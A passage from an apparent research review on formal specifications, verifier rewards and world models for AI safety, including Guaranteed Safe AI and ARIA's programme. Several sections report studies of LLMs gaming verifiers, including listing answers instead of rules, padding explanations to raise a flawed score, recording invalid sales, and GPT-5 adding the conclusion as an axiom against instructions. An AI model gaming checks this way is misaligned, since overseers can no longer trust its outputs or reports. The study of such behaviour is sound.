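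Yan and colleagues measured quality against a reference specification. They added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference, which Dafny can check by proving two implications:

$$P_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\mathrm{new}}, \qquad P_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\mathrm{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This reward requires the new precondition $P$ to accept every input that the reference precondition accepts, and the new postcondition $Q$ to imply the reference postcondition on those inputs. It stopped the fall in quality and lowered the verification rate only slightly. On a harder set of programs that combine several functions, a 14B model trained with this reward wrote specifications that verified in 14.0% of cases, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. The share at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

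An LLM had written the references too, and a weak reference limits what a model can learn from this reward. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of `findItem`, a function that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference specification required only that the item be in the list if the function returns true, so a function that always returned false would satisfy it. An LLM trained with a reward like Re:Form's added the requirement that the function find an item in the *first* position. This specification earned full credit because it was stronger than the reference, but a function could satisfy it and still miss every later item.

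SpecRL replaces the comparison with tests. It runs the program on sample inputs, changes the outputs so that they are wrong, and counts how many of the resulting input-output pairs a specification rejects. For `findItem`, there were eight such pairs. The reference specification rejected two, and the Re:Form-style specification rejected five. The LLM trained with SpecRL wrote a specification saying that the function returns true if and only if the item is in the list, and this specification rejected all eight.

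Half of SpecRL's maximum score of 1 depends on this share, and a specification can earn that half only if it verifies. Trivial contracts such as `ensures true` or `requires false` score 0, as do answers that alter the program. Without the penalty for trivial contracts, one that verified would score 0.5, while a nontrivial contract that compiled but did not verify would score only 0.2.

Huang and colleagues compared 7B models on programs outside the training set, with eight attempts per program:

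| 7B model | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |

The stricter reward also led to more successful proofs. Huang and colleagues explain that Dafny verifies a function using only the specifications of the functions it calls, so a weak specification for one function can block the proof of another that calls it.

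The researchers also trained a 1.5B model with parts of the reward removed. On a single attempt, its specifications rejected 22.2% of wrong outputs with the full reward and 19.1% without the test-based part. When the reward included tests but not verification, they rejected 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning. These comparisons did not isolate the penalty for trivial contracts, so its effect is unknown. The penalty may do little against a contract like the cowbell one, which is not literally empty.

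SpecRL's tests compare a specification with the program, not with what the program was meant to do. If the program has a bug, the highest-scoring specification will accurately describe the buggy behavior.

### Rules that list the examples

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. The LLM sees the properties of several trains and which ones go east, and has to find a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only that the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so it also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east") and explains nothing. Some answers disguised the list as a rule by saying that a train goes east if it contains one of several individually named cars.

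To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues checked each answer a second time, on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name but the same properties. The two puzzles are logically equivalent, so a real rule passes both checks, while a list of names fails the second. They called an answer a shortcut if it passed only the first check. The test covered 1,000 puzzles:

| LLM | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Correct rules in the hardest 250 |
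|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |

Eight LLMs produced no shortcuts, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of them had been trained with reinforcement learning from verifiers. Helff and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes shortcuts. The table alone doesn't establish that, because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and two OLMo models that did have such training produced no shortcuts. The result for OLMo-3.1 is more suggestive, because it had the same training as OLMo-3 for longer and produced 13.

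A controlled experiment supports the conclusion better, because its two training runs differed only in the verifier. Helff and colleagues trained one copy of a 7B OLMo model with the usual verifier and another with the stricter one with renamed trains. With the usual verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. Then the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had one run per verifier and used one type of puzzle.

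The stricter verifier is still a proxy, because a rule that fully described every car of every eastbound train would pass both checks but explain no more than a list of the trains' names.

### Measuring the true score during training

In most experiments of this kind, researchers can't measure the true quality of each answer during training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where a program can calculate that quality exactly. Access-control policies allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The LLM has to explain a decision by naming the features that led to it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, the researchers could compute which features mattered in each case. The true score rewards naming those features and penalises naming others.

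They trained 4B models for 150 steps with the exact score or with one of several flawed versions, and recorded the exact score of every answer. One flawed version rewarded the LLM for naming enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones. Naming every feature always settles the decision, and the LLM drifted towards doing that. One answer late in training named eight features where three had settled the decision. The flawed score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

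Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues had also audited the flawed scores on sample explanations of known quality. They measured how often each score preferred the worse of two explanations. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds:

| Score used in training | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
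| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| No penalty for extra features | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses some related features | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |

The score that checked only the decision was the least accurate measure of explanation quality, no better than chance, but the LLM did not learn to exploit it. Almost every answer stated the right decision from the start and received the full score, so the LLM had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The true score can still drift in such a run, and in one repeat it fell as far as it did under the score that ignored extra features.

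Random misreadings wasted part of the training signal but did not push the LLM towards any particular bad behaviour. Confusing related features did little harm because the score still ranked most answers correctly. In a single run, using an LLM judge to identify the cited features did no measurable harm.

The audit therefore predicted the kind of failure when taken together with two other pieces of information. The first was whether a score was too generous or too harsh, because generous errors did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones for the same amount of misranking. The second was how often every answer would get the same score, which had to come from a short trial run.

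Training with no penalty for extra features reduced performance by 0.218 points on average in the original experiment. Ten repeats with different software, models and settings all showed smaller losses, between 0.017 and 0.096 points, and seven of these were larger than two standard errors. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference and ruled out three. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

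Auditing a verifier takes fewer resources than training against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching the verifier automatically for loopholes before training starts. For example, a code checker might accept printed output as evidence that a program works. The equivalent search for a Dafny task would be to check whether a program that always returns 0 verifies.

### Reasoning training and later behaviour

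An LLM that learns to exploit weak specifications in training may also do so in later use, on tasks it was not trained on. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested LLMs in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. None used a formal verifier. In one, the LLM has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In another, it can reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

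One study compared four pairs of open-weight LLMs, each made up of a model and a version of it with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In all four pairs, the rate of exploitation rose, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had used maths and coding problems with automatic checks, which may explain the difference. Part of the increase could reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in complex settings to exploit them.

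The researchers also tested six LLMs at low and high reasoning effort, and all six exploited weak specifications more at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. GPT-5 mini showed the same tendency in the train puzzles.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the LLM not to use a specific exploit reduced the exploitation rate for every LLM except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This remedy requires knowing the exploit in advance. The second remedy gave the LLM a permitted way to give up on or skip tasks that had no honest solution. It greatly reduced exploitation by the OpenAI and xAI models but not by the others. It worked best in a data-entry setting, where an LLM could invent a summary of a missing article, and less well in the coding settings. In the data-entry setting, the rate fell below 3% for every LLM except Grok 4, at 7%.

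### Evidence against systematic gaming

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for exploitation in a task where it would be easy (*Do LLMs Game Formalization?*). They gave 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The LLM had to translate the premises into axioms in Lean, state the conclusion as a theorem, and prove or disprove it. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so an LLM could "prove" anything by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

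Kim and colleagues defined gaming as an unfaithful translation that lets a proof succeed where a faithful one would not. In the baseline condition, the LLM could answer true, false or uncertain. In another condition, the researchers asked it to prove "true" in one run and "false" in another, but allowed it to report failure. A third condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of reporting failure.

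The study found no systematic gaming. In the baseline condition, the LLMs answered "uncertain" in 27–43% of cases, and 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. When told to prove a specified answer, the LLMs reported failure in 40–76% of cases. On the larger set of 203 problems, an LLM proved both "true" and "false" for at most 11 problems in any condition, and most of these problems had faulty premises or labels.

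Across all three conditions, the LLMs proved a wrong definite answer 124 times, and an LLM judge found the translation faithful in 95 of these. The hint made unfaithful translations more common among the errors, at 35% (17 cases) compared with 16% (12 cases) in the other two conditions combined, though both counts are small.

The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages, in which the LLM first wrote the axioms and theorem and then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 outputs, despite an explicit instruction not to. In more than half of these, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts, and the additions were easy to detect by comparing the two stages.

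DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A faithful proof needs an extra premise that the Tokyo Games were the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it said "the last Olympics", after noting in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and then added the conclusion as an axiom, but its final answer was still "uncertain".

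The LLM judge missed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, so other cases may have gone undetected. The study covers only two LLMs, both well behind the best ones of late 2026. It is still good evidence that an LLM doesn't necessarily cheat a proof checker when it easily could.

### What may separate the cases

Pressure from training is the best-supported explanation for the difference. In the train puzzles and the access-control task, the same starting model learned to exploit a weak check when training rewarded passing it, but not when training used a stricter check. Kim and colleagues did not train the LLMs on their task or reward them for successful proofs. Earlier reasoning training may still affect how LLMs approach new tasks, but it doesn't make exploitation inevitable. GPT-5 gave only 4 shortcut answers in 1,000 train puzzles, while the much weaker GPT-5 nano gave 368. Helff and colleagues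 suggest that LLMs resort to shortcuts when the real task is too hard for them, which would also fit GPT-5's tendency to add axioms after failed proofs.

Who writes the specification seems to affect how models exploit it more than whether they do. The Dafny model could not change its contracts, so it could exploit only those that were already weak. The Re:Form models wrote their own contracts and could weaken any of them. But the LLMs in the logic study also wrote their own axioms, and their translations were mostly faithful when they did the whole task at once. Letting a model write its own specification is therefore probably most dangerous when the model is also rewarded for passing.

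Whether an LLM is allowed to report failure also seems to matter. In the logic study, "uncertain" and "failure" were acceptable answers, and the LLMs used them often. In Tan's first experiment, an LLM scored 1 for returning 0 cowbells but would have scored 0 for replying that the cowbell contract was too weak. Still, permission to give up didn't help some LLMs in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5 added its axioms even though its two-stage task allowed the answer "uncertain". No experiment has yet varied training pressure, authorship and permission to report failure separately on the same task, so their relative importance is unknown.

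## The assumptions that connect a specification to the world

A verifier can prove that a lift controller switches off the motor as soon as a certain sensor comes on. Passengers want the lift to stop level with the floor, which also depends on the brakes and the sensor's position. The proof supports that goal only if the assumptions about the brakes and sensor are true, and the verifier does not check those assumptions.

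### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out this dependence in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues as what it means to refine a requirement. The paper distinguishes three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines for its students:

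- The *requirement* $R$ is what the customer wants to be true of the environment, such as the lift stopping level with the floor.
- The *domain knowledge* $K$ is what is true of the environment without the machine or in spite of it, such as how far the car travels after the motor stops.
- The *specification* $S$ is what the machine must do, in terms that programmers can implement directly, such as switching off the motor when the sensor comes on.

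The three should fit together as follows:

$$K, S \vdash R$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $K$ and $S$, with no further knowledge of the environment. $S$ is the set of constraints that the verifier checks the machine against, and $R$ is the part of the objective that anyone has managed to state.

The lift example comes from *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), which uses $E$ for $K$. A rising car turns on the sensor when it is 8.25 inches below the floor, and it rises another 8 inches after the motor is turned off. If the controller turns the motor off at once, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. Suppose the requirement allows a quarter of an inch either way, so the proof succeeds. If the brakes then wear until the car needs 14 inches to stop, it will stop 5.75 inches above the floor and passengers will trip. The controller still satisfies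 $S$ and the proof is still valid, but $K$ is now false.

The controller can observe the sensor but not the car's position. *Requirements and Specification* (Tucker, 1998) summarises Jackson's 1995 talk "The World and the Machine" as saying that a specification describes only phenomena like this, which the world and the machine share. $K$ has to connect these phenomena to whatever the customer cares about. Sometimes no connection exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't detect which passenger pressed which button, so no software could meet this requirement.

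$K$ must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in use, which can be hard to predict. Jackson mentions traffic patterns and human habits as notorious cases. $K$ must also hold no matter how the machine behaves, a condition the maze controllers violated by blocking the other robot.

People also have to agree on what the formal terms refer to. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether one flight can have two legs on different planes. A proof about "flights" in an airline system may be worthless to someone who answers these questions differently. The mix-up of kelvin and Celsius in the greenhouse contract was the same kind of fault.

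The guarantee level can take account of $K$. Let $J(M, w)$ be the score of model $M$ if the world behaves as $w$, and treat $K$ as the set of behaviours that its statements allow. Then

$$g(C, K) = \inf\,\{\,J(M, w) : M \models C,\ w \in K\,\}$$

This guarantee applies to the real world only if the world's actual behaviour is in $K$. Assuming more about the world removes behaviours from $K$, which can raise the stated guarantee but never lower it, so designers get the highest stated guarantees by making the strongest assumptions.

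### Security failures outside the proofs

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published attacks on WPA2, the standard that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins such a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved years earlier that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides, and the attacks did not contradict either result.

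The device answers the third message with the fourth, then installs the key and starts using it. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key, which reset the counter that numbers the packets. The encryption is secure only if no two packets use the same key with the same number, so an attacker who blocked the fourth message could force numbers to repeat and decrypt some of the traffic.

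Here $R$ was that outsiders can't read the traffic. The proofs showed that the handshake keeps the key secret, but this ensures $R$ only if a device installs each key only once. The proofs left out that assumption because they did not model installation. Writing it down would have let engineers check it against the standard and real devices.

A case from April 2026 concerns software with a much more detailed proof. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in the Lean language. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a first-hand account, describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent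 attack the remaining code. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on when it runs. To store $n$ bytes of data, the runtime reserves $n + 24$ bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file can claim to contain $2^{64} - 1$ bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, and the addition then wraps around:

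$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read the whole claimed amount into them, which can overwrite other memory. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime works, so $K$ was false in this case. The Lean (2026) release notes for 14 April describe a fix that reports an out-of-memory error instead, and similar checks wherever the same mistake could occur.

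The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. A file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip tool compares the stated size with the actual size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip, so the fault was a missing specification, not a false assumption. The compression theorem could not have prevented the crash, because it applies only to data that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker can write any file.

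As in the distributed systems that Fonseca's team studied, the proofs held, and the failures occurred outside what they covered. Verification had evidently made lean-zip much safer, but attacks were now most likely to succeed through the runtime and the unverified parts.

### When a language model writes the domain knowledge

An engineer who doubts a lift's stopping distance can measure it, but an LLM usually writes $K$ from a description and what it has learned about similar systems. In a repair loop, it can also make a failing proof pass by adding assumptions. For example, it can assume that the brakes always stop the car within 8.5 inches, which is easier than designing a controller for worn brakes. A verifier can detect that assumptions contradict each other, but not that a consistent assumption is false, so someone has to compare $K$ with the world.

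Comparing a model with the world is easiest when the model describes existing software, because researchers can run the software and record what it does. SysMoBench, a benchmark that its developers describe in a 2026 article for ACM's operating-systems group, SIGOPS, tests LLMs this way. The idea came from asking Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several servers in agreement. Claude's model looked polished and passed the model checker, but it described Raft as the original paper presents it and had little to do with Etcd's code.

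SysMoBench gives an LLM the source code of eleven real systems, one at a time, and asks for a model of each in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. The evaluation has four stages:

| Stage | What it checks | Scores of leading LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The model compiles | Mostly near 100% |
| Runtime | The model checker can run it | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | Its steps match those of the real system | About 46% on average |
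| Invariants | It has the required safety and liveness properties | About 41% on average, from 16% to 81% |

To test conformance, the researchers record real runs of the system and cut them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. The model checker then checks whether the model's version of the action can make the same change. Each action gets its own score, which shows where a model goes wrong.

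Claude Sonnet made two errors in its model of ZooKeeper, a coordination service whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. In the real code, when a server changes its vote, the new vote overwrites the old one. The model instead added the new vote to a set and kept the old one, a pattern common in textbooks. Any later step that counts votes could then reach a state that the real system never enters. Servers in the model also ignored messages from a later election round than their own. A real server updates its round number and then processes the message, which happens in every election.

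A modelling error that adds behaviours can raise false alarms, which someone will probably investigate, but one that omits real behaviours can hide a bug, because the model checker never explores the states where the bug occurs. The vote error seems to do both, since the model replaces the correct state with a wrong one.

The low scores are for LLMs that produce a model directly. SysMoBench reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the code themselves, are already strong at this task. Specula, the SysMoBench team's own agent, gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current systems. However, a full conformance score covers only the behavior in the recorded runs. In one test, an action had no score because no run had used that part of the code. The comparison also simplifies some data. For instance, it reduces a server's log to its length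 and the term number of its latest entry, so it can miss a model's errors about older entries.

Most situations that an AI system might have to reason about don't come with source code. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs turn written descriptions into formal models of who can do what and with what results. Some situations were open-ended, such as one in which a robot at a private event in Riyadh receives conflicting instructions about mixed seating. Such a situation has no single correct model, since several may be reasonable. The researchers therefore also included nine simple games with known rules and wrote a reference model for each.

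Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a strict audit, which checked for example that they ran and that their probabilities added up. Only 28 matched the reference exactly, after allowing for different names and ordering:

| LLM | Reference structure reproduced | Generated structure that the reference supports | Exact matches (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 14% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 27% | 4 |
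| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 49% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 45% | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43% | 41% | 6 |

Claude Opus 5's models all passed the audit but had the lowest agreement, because the LLM tended to add things. In one bidding game, it added bids that the description ruled out and produced a model with 101 states. The older and weaker Llama 3.3 had the most exact matches, so a more capable LLM does not necessarily stay closer to a simple description.

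A model can differ from the reference without being wrong, for example by describing the same game in finer detail. On some games all five LLMs diverged from the reference, which suggests that the descriptions of those games could be read in several ways. The LLMs also had to answer without a reasoning phase. Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether the differences would have led to worse decisions, although an invented bid does change which strategies are available.

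In the open-ended situations that mirror everyday decisions, four of the five LLMs mostly left things out of their models. Ten of Claude's eleven valid models included chance events, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's eleven. In another set of scenarios, naming the country changed the structure of the models but barely changed the results of an automated check of their content. Some of these differences may be random, because each LLM produced only one model per condition, and even identical requests in the game experiment gave different structures.

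LLM-written models can be very reliable when someone supplies the rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM the rules of three small simulated worlds in plain language and had it write each as a program. One world simulated a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. A program was acceptable if it ran without breaking stated conditions. The programs matched the true rules on all 24 test runs of 20 steps. When the same LLM predicted each step directly, it got none of the 24 runs completely right. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the chance of $t$ correct steps in a row is about $(1-\epsilon)^t$, or 36% for a 5% error rate and 20 steps.

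Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that once the program reproduces the stated rules exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, which translates raw observations into the program's variables. But a program can pass their check without reproducing the rules. When a weaker LLM wrote the programs, all of them passed, yet none got every branch of the rules right. The researchers knew this only because they had written the true rules themselves.

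They also measured how much wrong answers from such worlds can hurt. They trained an LLM on diagnosis problems from 256 simulated medical specialties and tested it on new ones. It got 35% right when trained on exact answers. When they replaced every training answer with a plausible wrong one, it got 19%, below the 23% from guessing by how common each disease was. A program with a false rule would make the same mistake every time, so training on its answers would teach the LLM that mistake.

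### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems come with a proof of the form $K, S \vdash R$. A *world model*, which plays the role of $K$, describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification*, which is like $R$, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

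Advocates of proof mainly argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof about an AI system's outputs would also work if nobody understood the system's internals. The dispute is mostly about whether anyone can supply a good enough world model and specification.

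Supporters argue that describing harm is easier than describing everything people want. Engineers already write specifications for avoiding collisions, and Dalrymple and colleagues think it is feasible to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They point out that designers can define safe driving for a whole car but not correct object recognition for its camera software. They also require safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that nothing is gained by optimising further.

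Critics ask how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that "harmful advice" is very hard to formalise, and that a proxy for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it. In a published reply to critics, supporters largely concede this for chatbots. They say the approach suits areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. There, designers can verify a simpler property than overall safety, for example that a basic backup controller could always take over in time.

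This reply leads some critics to a more basic objection, that supporters argue guarantees are necessary for highly capable general AI but feasible in narrow, closed domains. Supporters answer that many narrow guarantees would add up, and that secure software especially would limit the damage people or AI systems could do. That is a good reason to build such systems, but general-purpose assistants would still lack the guarantee that the proposal was supposed to provide.

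A second argument is that the world model can be imprecise as long as its errors overstate the danger. $g(C, K)$ is a real guarantee whenever $K$ includes everything the world actually does, even if $K$ also includes impossible behaviours. For example, a proof that covers everything a person might do doesn't require predicting what they will do. Supporters give the example of screening DNA for viruses. Predicting how ill a virus would make someone is hopeless, but a virus can't infect a person if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. A rule based on this would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would cover only infection by viruses.

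Critics doubt that such a model can be both broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. A traffic model in which other drivers may do anything covers whatever real drivers do, but no car is provably safe from collisions in it, because someone could ram the car while it was parked. If the model assumes that drivers obey the law, the proof succeeds but the assumption is false. One critic, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, dismissed useful models of this kind as infeasible.

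Supporters reply that a model can leave out most detail. They cite a table-tennis robot that beats most people after learning in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with just three extra springs. They acknowledge that nobody has proved how far the springs differ from real rubber. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be relied on to cover everything that might happen.

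Supporters would also monitor the system in use and switch to a backup controller if the world stopped matching the model. The guarantee depends on $K$ and the monitor checks $K$, so critics seem mistaken when they object that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real. A lift could measure its stopping distance on every trip and take itself out of service when gradual brake wear made the distance too long. But a monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch before harm occurs, and a snapped cable might give no warning.

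The third argument is that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the system meets its specification with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. If nobody can give a probability, the proof can cover a set of possible models instead.

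One objection is that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a less reliable model only weakens the guarantee, and that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, which this one makes explicit. They add that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that the world is predictable enough to model. That inference is doubtful, because a system can succeed by correcting its course as it goes, without a model that covers every outcome.

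The value of $\epsilon$ is also an assumption. If it comes from past data and the AI system changes how people behave, the true error rate may be higher than the measured rate. Supporters suggest verifying a system for only a short period and checking it again before the next. This raises the bound for each period, but it doesn't cover harm that starts during one period and appears much later.

Writing detailed world models by hand would take enormous effort, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that LLMs could write them and human experts could audit them. Results from SysMoBench and from Djaffal and colleagues suggest that the experts would have to check more than whether a model runs. Specula's scores are more encouraging, but it modeled software that the researchers could run as often as they liked, which they could not do with a power grid during a blackout.

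### ARIA's revised programme

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI also asked for a working demonstration. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was originally meant to provide one. Its first thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

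The second thesis, which appeared in May 2026, relies less on consensus and sets more ambitious goals for the tools. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training its own AI models to building tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It wants to use AI to do formal modelling and verification faster, at a larger scale and in more areas, so that people can check what AI produces.

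The programme runs until the end of 2027. One part is the development of an open-source toolkit in which many AI agents can build models and proofs together. The other applies current methods to real problems, starting with cybersecurity. Earlier US research had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter, but writing the proofs took too much work for most systems. ARIA expects AI to reduce that work. It hopes to extend the methods later to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices.

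Starting with software avoids much of the dispute about world models, because software is far easier to describe exactly than people or power grids. Proofs about software still depend on assumptions, however, as the Lean runtime bug showed in the same spring. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people state what they want and find hidden assumptions. For scientific models of the climate or epidemics, where much of the causal structure is uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

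## Testing whether a specification says what was meant

A proof cannot show that a specification captures what its user wants, so testers compare the specification with partial evidence of that intention, such as examples of right and wrong answers or an expert's specification for the same task.

### Right answers and altered answers

Suppose the task is to return the maximum of a list of whole numbers $xs$, and an LLM writes the postcondition that the result $r$ is at least as large as every element:

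$$\forall x \in xs:\ x \le r$$

For the list [3, 7, 5] the right answer is 7, which the postcondition accepts. The tester then alters the answer. The postcondition rejects 5, because 7 is larger, but it accepts 9, which isn't in the list. A program that returned the maximum plus two would therefore verify. A second clause fixes this:

$$(\forall x \in xs:\ x \le r)\ \wedge\ r \in xs$$

This version accepts 7 and rejects both 5 and 9. If the tester had tried only 5 as a wrong answer, the first version would have passed too.

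A specification can also be too strict, and it can be wrong about inputs as well as outputs. Each kind of fault needs its own kind of example:

| Fault in the specification | Example that exposes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The result need not be in the list | [3, 7, 5] with result 9 | Accepts a wrong output |
| The result must be larger than the element at every other position | [7, 7, 3] with result 7 | Rejects a right output |
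| The list must have at least two elements | [4] | Rejects a valid input |
| The list may be empty | [ ] | Accepts an invalid input |

Lahiri and colleagues proposed such a test in 2024. The specification must first hold for every pair in a set of inputs and correct outputs. The tester then changes the outputs and measures the share of altered pairs that the specification rejects. A good specification may still accept some altered pairs, because a task can have several correct answers. People can use the test before anyone has written a program. It exposed the specification for shared elements that an empty list satisfied. In the same evaluation, it also found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that came from copying errors. SpecRL later used a similar score as a training reward.

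Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured what such examples miss. They used Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust. They took LLM-written specifications that were equivalent to a reference and passed every example, and made each one stricter or looser in a known way. Of the 943 changed versions that still verified, the examples exposed 82%, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of change:

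| Change to the specification | Versions exposed |
|---|---|
| Forbids some valid inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Allows some invalid inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Allows some wrong outputs | 334 of 415 |
| Forbids some right outputs | 0 of 72 |

The last row follows from how the researchers made the examples. They paired each input with only one correct output, the one the reference program produced, and the stricter specifications still allowed that output. If the task were to find any shortest route between two towns, a specification that required the reference program's route would pass this test but reject correct programs that returned a different one.

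A test that scores only the postcondition can also miss a faulty precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification for the task of returning any integer larger than $x$. Its postcondition, $y > x$, accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one in their examples, so the specification would get a perfect score on such a test. But its precondition was "false", which excluded every input, so any program would satisfy the specification.

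### How well language models do

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used all four kinds of example to test LLMs on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. Each LLM worked as an agent that could run Verus and try its specification on three sample cases. The specification then had to pass a hidden set. The complete tests averaged more than 200 examples per problem. Many of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs.

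| LLM | Passed every example | Passed every example that it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
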